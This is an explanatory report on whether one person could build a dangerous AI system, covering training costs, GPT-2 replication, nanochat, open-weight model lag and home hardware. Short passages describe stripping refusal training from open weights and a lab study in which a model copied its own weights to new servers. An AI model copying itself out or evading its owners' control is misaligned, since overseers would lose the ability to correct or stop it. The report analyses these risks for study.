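# Whether one individual with current tools could build a dangerous AI system, and what limits that

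## What building an AI system takes, and what would make one dangerous

The most capable AI systems come from a handful of companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. But anyone can download capable models for free, rent powerful chips by the hour, or subscribe to commercial programs that write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Researchers and governments therefore ask whether an individual builder could use these tools to build a dangerous AI system. An individual builder here means one person without an organisation's staff, money or data centre, who can spend between a few dollars and some tens of thousands.

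Whether one person could build a dangerous AI system depends on what "build" and "dangerous" mean. Building can mean training a new model from raw text, or spending an afternoon connecting an existing model to an email account. A dangerous system can be one that helps defraud a pensioner, or one that nobody can switch off. One person can plainly build a dangerous system in the loosest sense of both words, but there is no known case of one person doing so in the strictest sense.

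### Three ways to build

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them, set during training. In training, the model predicts the next token throughout a large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. Running the trained model to get answers is called inference, and it does not change the parameters.

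The most demanding way to build an AI system is to train a model from scratch, starting from random parameters. For leading models, the first and most intensive stage occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to Bengio and colleagues. By contrast, one person can now train a model comparable to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, for under $100.

A cheaper way is to adapt an open-weight model, whose parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify. Open-weight is a weaker condition than open-source. As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), developers often publish the weights but keep the training data and code private. Outsiders then cannot reproduce the model, but for most purposes they don't need to, because the weights are the product of the expensive training.

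Builders adapt such a model through post-training, which is further training that changes its skills or behaviour. The most common form is fine-tuning, in which the builder trains the model on a fairly small set of chosen examples. When a stronger model has written those examples, the technique is called distillation. Fine-tuning can require only modest computing resources. One popular method freezes the original parameters and trains only a small add-on. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, or almost 16.8 million, a typical add-on might contain 65,536, about 0.4 percent as many. Companies also use post-training to teach their models to refuse harmful requests, but a person who holds the weights can remove that behaviour with further training.

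The last way, building an agent, involves no training. An agent is a model connected to tools and run in a loop so that it can carry out multi-step tasks. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code. If the user asks for the cheapest train to Vienna, the harness passes the request to the model, the model writes a search command, and the harness runs the search and returns the results. This loop repeats until the task is finished or the agent gets stuck. The person who assembles the system supplies the goal, the tools and the permissions, but nearly all of the ability comes from the model.

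Someone who builds an agent on a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) controls a far more capable system than someone who trains a model alone, even though the second person has done much more engineering.

### Compute, data, expertise and access

Compute is the easiest of the inputs to measure. Engineers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic. Van Duijn and colleagues give the usual approximation for the total that goes into a model:

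training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from the operations each parameter takes part in for each token, about two when the model makes its prediction and about four when the algorithm works backwards to find how the parameter should change.

Suppose someone trains a model of 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰), or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second, the right order of magnitude for data-centre hardware, would finish in about two weeks. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, it would cost about $670.

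Meta trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, six thousand times as much, which would take the single chip 228 years. Renting more chips would shorten the time, but the cost would still be about $4 million. As Puri notes in *Small models, big threats* (2026), the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk even higher, at 10²⁵ FLOP. On these assumptions, that much compute would cost about $56 million, more than an individual builder could save.

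Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter. The rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed training budget is about 20. Training a small model for so long is wasteful by that standard, but sensible if many people will run the model afterwards, because the result is both fairly good and cheap to use. Anyone who downloads it gets these benefits without paying for the training.

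Inference costs almost nothing by comparison. Without the correction step, each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a thousand-token answer from Llama 3 8B needs some 16 trillion operations, roughly one part in 45 billion of what went into training. For a home computer the harder condition is usually memory, because the parameters have to fit:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

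A model with eight billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, can shrink it to 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality. A model with a trillion parameters would still need 500 gigabytes at 4 bits, far more memory than an ordinary desktop has. These figures are minimums because the program also keeps a working record of the text, which grows as the text gets longer. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed.

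Raw data is fairly easy to get, since the non-profit Common Crawl gives away billions of web pages. The work is in removing duplicates, menus and junk, and in choosing the right mixture of what remains. Fine-tuning needs far less data. Van Duijn and colleagues report research in which starting from a larger model improved the results of fine-tuning more than collecting further examples did, so what a person can achieve by adapting a model depends heavily on which models other people have released.

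The expertise needed is harder to quantify. Large training runs are prone to sudden failures that may take an experienced engineer to catch. A harmful project also requires knowledge of its subject, such as computer networks, bank transfers or microbiology. AI systems now supply some of this knowledge, and how much of it they can replace is one of the main points in dispute.

The remaining option is to use a model someone else has made. A company that keeps its weights private can sell access to a model while refusing requests, monitoring customers and closing accounts. These measures and the refusals trained into the model are its safeguards. They become much less effective once the weights are public. Nobody can recall a published model, and Özcan and colleagues observe that licence terms against misuse are difficult to enforce. A builder who chooses an open model to avoid these safeguards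 gives up a little ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag behind the best closed models at four months in the first part of 2026.

### Three levels of danger

The lowest level of danger is serious harm to some victims, such as a scam that uses a cloned voice to persuade a parent to send money, or sexual extortion with fabricated pictures. The next level is harm on a large scale, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital network or robs many thousands of people. The highest level includes catastrophe, meaning mass death or comparable destruction, and the loss of human control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The borders between levels are rough, but others have drawn similar ones. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* proposes terms that include both a "serious AI incident" and an "AI disaster".

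Much confusion comes from treating evidence for one level as evidence for another. Puri, a researcher at the RAND research institute, offers some of the clearest evidence for the lower levels. He broke historical cases of disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and deepfakes into the texts, recordings and images that the attacker would have had to produce. Using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, he measured how much computing it took to generate each item on a single older data-centre chip, and varied the assumptions to get a range of estimates. One chip was enough for a large part of the range for every type of attack. Ten chips, which would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, were more than enough for even the highest estimates.

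This is good evidence that a shortage of compute does not protect the victims of fraud. Regulators could not easily create such a shortage, because the ordinary work Puri measured for comparison, such as predicting protein structures and transcribing customer calls, needed more compute than the attacks did. But the simulation estimated what it takes to produce the material, not whether the material would succeed, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough to carry out the campaigns. The simulation also provides no evidence about catastrophe, because being able to write a million false posts does not make an AI system on a desktop computer any more able to escape its owner's control.

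Loss of control has different requirements. Bengio and colleagues divide them into capability, a propensity to use that capability against human intentions, and an environment that gives the system enough access to do damage. An individual could supply the last two fairly easily. Telling an agent to evade control may be enough for the propensity, and giving it passwords and a payment card provides some of the access. But a single person cannot simply decide to add capability. In one laboratory study, experimenters presented a set of weights to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers. However, models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent a cloud computer, and they lost track of their progress on long tasks.

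Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026, from evidence published before December 2025, that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. That conclusion may not hold for later systems. They also cite an estimate that the length of task an agent can complete doubles about every seven months. If that pace held, the length would more than triple within a year.

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues acknowledged that they had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against treating this as proof of safety. They are right about new models, which few people have had time to misuse. But the lack of catastrophe is some evidence that older models are safe, since people with all sorts of motives have had access to them for years.

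### Uplift and the binding constraint

Some harm that involves AI could have happened without it. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the other means available. Researchers measure it by giving the same task to people with the system and people without it. If 20 out of 100 novices succeed with a search engine, and 25 out of 100 succeed with both a search engine and a model, the uplift is 5 percentage points. A newly released open model may provide little uplift to someone who already has a similar one, although Bengio and colleagues caution that a series of small increases can add up to a large one.

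A binding constraint is the one shortage that decides the outcome, so easing the others would change little. A fraudster who has a hundred thousand convincing messages but no bank account to receive the money would be helped by a willing accomplice at a bank, but not by a better model. In biology the constraint may be physical materials and laboratory work, though Bengio and colleagues find it hard to tell how much such barriers still hold people back. Once free models have removed the shortage of compute, another shortage, perhaps of expertise, becomes the binding constraint.

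Judging a claim that one person has made a dangerous AI requires knowing what the person built, who they were, what the system cost, what harm it did or could do, and what stopped it from doing more. Knowing only that the system exists or that its maker meant harm is not enough.

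## Training a language model alone: GPT-2 and nanochat

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the text of 8 million web pages. The company withheld the full model and released only a version with less than a tenth as many parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse.

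GPT-2 was weak by later standards. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and even on familiar topics such as Brexit, only about half of its attempts were reasonable. But it could stay coherent for a page or more, and OpenAI considered the quality of its writing unprecedented.

OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped to limit who did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many researchers suspected that OpenAI was seeking publicity and complained that secrecy made the results harder to check.

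### Reproducing GPT-2

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in computer science at the Technical University of Munich, decided to build the full model himself and give it away. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he reports that he had never used a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-2, or a TPU, the Google chip on which he trained it. He spent about 200 hours on the project, mostly in a university computer room with an old laptop, and €600 to €800 on cloud services. The chips would have been the main expense, but Google lent them to him free through a programme for researchers. Whenever he ran short, he told the staff, who usually gave him what he asked for. He ended up with about a week on a machine more powerful than OpenAI's.

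Leahy announced he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking to OpenAI and other researchers, he decided not to publish it.

His model also turned out to be bad. In an *Addendum* he compared it with GPT-2 by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely words. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and Leahy's model 109. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the small version OpenAI had already released.

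Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI, so compute did not limit him. OpenAI had left out details of the training, and his substitutes for them made his model much worse. He had also let some of the training text get into his tests, so his early measurements did not show how poor the model was. Leahy believed he had found the causes and could easily fix them, but he chose not to continue.

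Two master's students at Brown University did better a few months later. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that these students also had no experience with language models. They modified the code of Grover, a similar model from another research group, and most of Grover's settings worked unchanged. Their copy scored close to GPT-2 on most tests, and they put it online for anyone to use. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided it. Their result suggests that working code can replace much of the expertise a beginner lacks.

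By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, but no full-sized copy was public until the Brown students released theirs that month. The model had stayed private largely because the people who could publish it chose not to. Meanwhile, OpenAI released successively larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the episode, calls this staged release and explains that it left time to study the risks at each size.

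OpenAI released the full model in November. Readers rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next smaller version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that fine-tuned versions could write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but that covers only nine months and only what one company could observe, so it is weak evidence that GPT-2 was harmless. There is stronger evidence that withholding the model delayed a public copy by about six months.

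### What nanochat does

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released nanochat, a free program of about 8,000 lines that trains a small chatbot from scratch. The programmer Simon Willison reported in a piece titled *nanochat* that four hours of training on a rented machine, at a cost of about $100, produced a model that could hold a conversation. Twelve hours produced one slightly better than GPT-2.

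Nanochat first builds a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. According to its documentation, the program scans about 2 billion characters to build a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens. Pretraining, the initial training on raw text, then uses about 10 billion tokens and takes most of the computing. The resulting model can continue a passage but is not much use as a chatbot until it goes through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. This stage also trains it to use simple tools and answer multiple-choice questions. The user can then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. After that, the user can run standard tests or talk to the model on a web page.

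The user has few decisions to make. A single setting, the number of layers in the network, determines the model's width, the length of training and almost everything else. Leahy had to guess at settings like these in 2019. With 24 to 26 layers, the model is about as good as GPT-2.

Karpathy judges whether a model matches GPT-2 by its CORE score, an average over 22 tests on which GPT-2 gets 0.2565. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 TPUs for 168 hours, which at $8 per chip-hour comes to about $43,000. In January 2026 nanochat beat that score after 3.04 hours on one rented machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73. The cost fell by a factor of almost 600 in seven years, or about 2.5 each year. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, credits the saving to a combination of better chips, software, training methods and data.

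The record has fallen further since. Karpathy's log, nanochat's *Leaderboard*, covers runs up to 9 March 2026. RepoPilot, a service that summarises code projects, lists a later run of 1.65 hours.

| Date in 2026 | Hours | Cost at $24 an hour | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | $73 | Starting point |
| 2 February | 2.91 | $70 | Faster, less precise arithmetic |
| 5 February | 2.76 | $66 | More text in each training step |
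| 4 March | 2.02 | $48 | New dataset from Nvidia |
| 9 March | 1.80 | $43 | Changes found by an AI agent |
| 14 March | 1.65 | $40 | More automated research |

These times cover only pretraining, not testing. The same settings also don't always beat GPT-2. When Karpathy repeated the 4 March run seven times without changing the settings, the average score beat GPT-2's, but three runs fell short.

The run of 9 March is unusual because an agent had found all the improvements by experimenting on a smaller model without supervision. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, mentions nanochat among the anecdotal evidence that agents can speed up AI research. If they can, one person might need less expertise to improve a training method, though the agent would still need chips for its experiments.

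None of this makes the finished model dangerous. Karpathy compares talking to the nanochat model to talking to a kindergartener. Someone who wanted to produce spam in 2026 would get far better results from a downloaded model, for less money and without training anything.

### The price of a larger model

A more worrying possibility is that one person could train something much stronger. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, makes a useful yardstick. OpenAI has not published its training compute, but outside estimates put it at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The $73 run used 4.33 × 10¹⁹, according to the documentation for nanochat. Buying GPT-4's compute at the same rate would therefore cost:

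(2 × 10²⁵) ÷ (4.33 × 10¹⁹) × $73 ≈ $34 million

The eight-chip machine would need 160 years to finish, so the builder would have to rent thousands of chips at once.

Even $34 million is optimistic, because it assumes that each chip would work as fast as in Karpathy's run, which sustained about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, half the theoretical maximum. The earlier estimate of $56 million for 10²⁵ FLOP assumed only 10¹⁴ operations a second. Chips spend more time waiting for one another when thousands of them work together. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that two Chinese companies got between 15 and 35 percent of the maximum in pretraining, on chips with slower connections than the H100. At 25 percent, the cost would double to about $67 million.

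Suppose, however, that the price starts at $34 million and keeps falling 2.5-fold a year, as it did for GPT-2. It has to fall by a factor of 3,400 to reach $10,000:

ln(3,400) ÷ ln(2.5) ≈ 8.9 years

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate the wait is only half as long:

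ln(3,400) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 4.5 years

The sixfold figure counts arithmetic, not dollars, so cheaper chips would shorten the wait further.

Both answers are rough, mainly because of the starting price. The $34 million buys as much compute as GPT-4's training used, but a builder only needs to match GPT-4's ability, which takes less compute now because training methods have improved since 2023. If the compute requirement fell sixfold a year for three years, matching GPT-4 would now take 216 times less compute and cost about $160,000. The price would reach $10,000 in another year and a half. If the requirement fell threefold a year, matching GPT-4 would cost about $1.25 million now, and the price would take more than four years to reach $10,000.

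The trends may not hold for a model of a different size. Karpathy found that settings tuned on small models did not always work on larger ones, although the agent's discoveries in March carried over well from 12 layers to 24. Both models are tiny, and a GPT-4-sized training run uses about 460,000 times as much compute as the larger one.

The speed of nanochat's progress is also an unreliable guide to future gains. The time to match GPT-2 fell from 12 hours in October 2025 to 1.65 hours in March 2026, a sevenfold improvement in five months. Karpathy took most of the changes behind the January record from modded-nanogpt, an earlier project in which volunteers compete to train a small model quickly. A new project can adopt years of accumulated improvements in a few months, but it can't repeat that gain.

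### How fast the compute requirement falls

The sixfold figure is open to dispute. Ho and colleagues used about 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, to rate about 200 models on a single scale of ability. They estimated how much of the progress among leading models came from using more compute, and attributed the rest to better software. They acknowledge that one number oversimplifies what a model can do, and that developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks without making it better at anything else.

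Estimates of efficiency gains in pretraining alone came to about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. The highest estimates track the fall in the least compute that anyone has used to reach a given test score. For 2023 to 2025, these ranged from 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how the results were averaged.

Critics consider the catch-up method unreliable. The annual decline was about twofold at one level of ability and almost 30,000-fold at another, which suggests that a few unusual models can greatly change the result. Some newer models may have done well because their training data included test questions. Others "reason" at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to use.

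Someone working alone is trying to repeat what a company has already done, so the relevant kind of progress is catching up. But catching up is fast partly because of distillation, in which a new model learns from a stronger one. A builder who uses distillation is not strictly training alone, and has little reason to train a model if the stronger one is free to download. A threefold decline in cost looks too slow as an estimate of catching up, but the evidence is too scattered to say when a model with GPT-4's ability will cost $10,000 to train.

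### The frontier and the cost of experiments

Leading companies are spending more on training even as a fixed level of ability gets cheaper. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016. They projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about $500 million on the final runs for its released models in 2024.

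GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. A person with good savings could nearly have paid for one of the best language models in the world, if they had known how to build it. In 2024, $10,000 would have covered 1/50,000 of the cost of OpenAI's final training runs. Better methods will improve an individual's models but won't close this gap, because the companies use them too. If the companies' spending keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, the same $10,000 will cover about one part in 4 million after five years, and the individual's models will fall further behind.

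Final training runs also account for a minority of what companies spend on research computing. Before a final run, developers test ideas at small scale, generate training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, 9.6 percent of it on final runs. The share was 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

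These percentages are estimates with wide margins of error. MiniMax's depends heavily on a guess about Hailuo, its family of video models. Without Hailuo, its percentage drops to about 12 percent. But all three companies used most of their research compute for something other than the models they released, even though OpenAI's budget was more than 20 times larger than either of the others.

Cottier and colleagues found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, when their equity in the company was counted. Hardware made up 47 to 67 percent, and energy made up the small remainder. An individual has no staff to pay but cannot do the work of hundreds of specialists in a reasonable time.

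Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the frontier can learn from others which ideas work, and so should spend a larger share of its compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally. Nanochat is a more extreme case of building on others' work, because its users don't have to repeat the experiments that Karpathy and the modded-nanogpt volunteers ran, or collect and clean the data themselves.

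Following a published recipe saves money, but improving on one is still expensive. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes an attempt to improve such a recipe using two commercial agents. Over two weeks, the agents made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours of chip time. They reduced the number of training steps needed to reach a target by 2 percent, from 2,990 to 2,930. Prime Intellect used idle chips, but at $3 an hour the experiment would have cost about $42,000. The agents did the repetitive work and much of the skilled work, which left computing as the main expense.

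Failed training runs cost less on a home computer, but they still take time. The notes to *nanochat d24 base champion* (2026) describe a 24-layer model that its maker apparently trained on an RTX 4070, a gaming card. Its CORE score was 0.1514, far below GPT-2's. The maker documented 14 failed recipes for turning it into a chatbot. The chat versions scored about 27 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25 percent. The maker had the same code from Karpathy as everyone else, but a gaming card does far less computation in a day than eight H100s.

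### Borrowing computers over the internet

Someone who cannot pay for the chips might try to borrow them from strangers. The usual way of training makes this hard because the machines must combine their results after every step. A model with 10 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 20 gigabytes. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would need more than two hours to send that once, and training takes many thousands of steps.

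Newer methods let each machine work alone for many steps and compress what it sends. Prime Intellect used them in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 6 × 10²² FLOP, about 1,400 times as much as Karpathy's run and less than 1/300 of the estimate for GPT-4. Training worked despite the slow connections, but the participants contributed servers with eight data-centre chips each, not home computers. For INTELLECT-2 in 2025, the company started with an open-weight model from Alibaba and used the network only for reinforcement learning.

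Pooling many people's computers spreads the cost of training but does not reduce it. If each gaming card sustained 3 × 10¹³ operations a second, 10,000 of them would have to run continuously for about two years to match the compute used to train GPT-4, even if no time were lost to communication. The model would also have to be split between machines, since it would not fit in one card's memory. An individual would have to persuade thousands of people to lend their computers and pay for the electricity, and it would be difficult to hide what the computers were doing.

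## Running open models at home: the lag and the hardware

Models better than GPT-4 are free to download, so an individual doesn't need ten thousand borrowed gaming cards to get one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from August 2025, fits on a single gaming card. In data that the research group Epoch AI collected, it answers 62 percent of the questions correctly on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level science. GPT-4 answered 31 percent correctly in 2023.

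Someone who downloads a model is limited by its lag and needs a computer big enough to run it. The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its appearance in an open or cheaper one. People usually quote a lag of a few months, but that figure is for models too large for any ordinary home computer.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. As the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the method estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on the same scale.

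From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed model, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI measured the lag for each day by going back to the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average difference in score was 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. In an earlier measurement covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found a lag of three months and a difference of about 7 points.

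"Not clearly better" is a lenient test. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the best estimate of the open model's score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months.

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, illustrates the difference. It was the top-scoring open model in Epoch's data in late May, with 151.6 points. GPT-5, from August 2025, had 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November, had 153.5. On the best estimates, K2.6 had passed GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, which was already six months old. But the margins of error for K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap widely, so the two can count as level under the lenient test.

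The size of the gap in points also suggests a longer lag. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

Six or seven months is therefore a better estimate of how long open models take to match closed ones on these tests, though the two become hard to tell apart after about four months.

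*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives newer figures for the lag, counted in days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind when it was released in December.

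The estimated lag also depends heavily on the index used. For Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, scaling01 estimated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's main index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary Epoch score. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is good at those. It was much weaker on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, where it trailed a closed model that was seven months old.

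### Why the real lag may be longer

Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, probably because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Kimi K3 may have outscored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on tests the firm selected, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to the better software around Fable and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

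Some abilities also reach open models more slowly than average. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on computer security tasks. The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that used photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

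Companies also have models they don't sell, which complicates estimates of the lag. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, but the company announced it only in April and then limited who could use it. Kimi K3 was about five months behind models on public sale, but scaling01 projected that Chinese models would not reach Mythos Preview's estimated score until March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. That projection extends a trend line and uses a converted score for Mythos, so it could easily be off by several months.

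Whether to count unreleased models when measuring the lag depends on the purpose. A person choosing between an open model and a subscription can ignore them, because neither option includes them. Someone measuring how much warning the world gets before an ability becomes free to download should count from when the ability first exists, even in an unreleased model.

Some evidence also suggests that open models are catching up faster. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, it took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that the time halves with each era. It is plausible that the time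 is shrinking, but the halving is not well established, because three eras are very few for a trend, six months is not half of 8.5, and they chose the benchmarks partly by taste.

### What fits on a gaming card

Epoch AI's other measurement, from August 2025, is closer to what someone at home would face. Epoch measured how long the best models' abilities took to become available on a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. It fitted one trend line to the best models of any kind and another to the best open models small enough for the card, then measured the average distance between them. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro and 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, it was 12.4 months.

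For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. In July 2025, LG released EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 74 percent and fits on the card.

More recent data suggest a lag near the upper end of the range. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Epoch AI lists as the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model. It scored 144.9 on Epoch's index, about the same as Google's best model from March 2025, 11 months earlier. This is a single comparison with a wide margin of error, and the hosted version may not perform exactly like the downloadable one.

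Epoch based its limit on model size on the card's memory. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, or 29.8 in the binary units programmers use. Epoch set aside 2 of these units for overhead and 6.6 for the model's working record of about 8,000 tokens of text. The rest holds the parameters, which take about 0.54 bytes each when stored at 4 bits, so the card can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters.

Long tasks leave less room for the model itself. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens before they finish an answer, and Epoch estimates that the working record then takes 15 units instead of 6.6. That leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. Agents often need long records too, because they have to keep track of commands, results and earlier steps. Models run on a gaming card are therefore likely to lag further behind on agent work than on exam questions, unless the user compresses the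 record. The lone attacker behind BOSSAI, a system of twelve agents, had trouble with local models.

### Why "open" does not mean "runs at home"

The open models with the shortest lags are far larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up:

2.8 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

That would fill 44 gaming cards of 32 gigabytes each, with no room left for the text. The actual download is larger, about 1.56 terabytes according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and would take 49 cards.

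The table shows the same calculation for other open models, using the August 2025 price of $2,500 a card.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Cards needed | Cost of cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 22 billion | 11 GB | 1 | $2,500 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 32 billion | 16 GB | 1 | $2,500 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 118 GB | 4 | $10,000 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 18 | $45,000 |
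| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 | $110,000 |

These are minimum costs, because they exclude the computers that hold the cards, the connections between them and the electricity. A shortage of memory chips pushed up computer prices in 2026, so the cards have probably become more expensive too.

The non-profit Mozilla has charted how much ability a builder gives up by using less hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that in September 2026 the best open model of any size was within about three points of the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index. The best model that fits on one server trailed the leader by 10 points, and the best that fits on one chip trailed by 23. A model that fits on one chip may still not fit on a gaming card. One of the models Tom's Hardware mentions as an exception to the need for large clusters requires at least 180 gigabytes of memory, which means an expensive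 data-centre chip.

Someone who wants to run a large model can rent the hardware instead of buying it. The $24-an-hour machine that trains nanochat has 640 gigabytes of memory on its chips. Three such machines could in principle hold Kimi K3, for $72 an hour. An eight-hour day would cost $576, well within an individual's means, but running them continuously for a month would cost about $52,000. vLLM is a popular program for running models, and its developers recommend at least eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips for K3.

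A home user could also run the model very slowly, with a program that leaves the parameters on a disk and reads them as needed. Amazon Ergo uses only 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token, according to Raschka's label. At 4 bits, that is 27.5 gigabytes to read per token. A fast home drive that reads 7 gigabytes a second would take about four seconds per token and more than an hour for a thousand-token answer. An agent that had to write 100,000 tokens to finish a task would need about four and a half days. Ordinary computer memory is many times faster than a disk, but few home computers have 550 gigabytes of it, and the shortage has made it more expensive to add.

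The easiest option is to pay a hosting company per token, which requires no hardware and gives access to the largest open models at full speed. But the host can see what customers ask for and close their accounts, which restores some of the control that open weights were supposed to remove. The short lags apply to people who rent hardware or pay a host, while those who run everything privately on one graphics card are closer to a year behind.

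### The falling price of a given ability

The cost of using a model with a given level of ability falls quickly. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* gives Mozilla's estimate that the price of output as good as GPT-4's fell from about $20 per million tokens to $0.40 in three years. That is a 50-fold fall, or about 3.7-fold a year.

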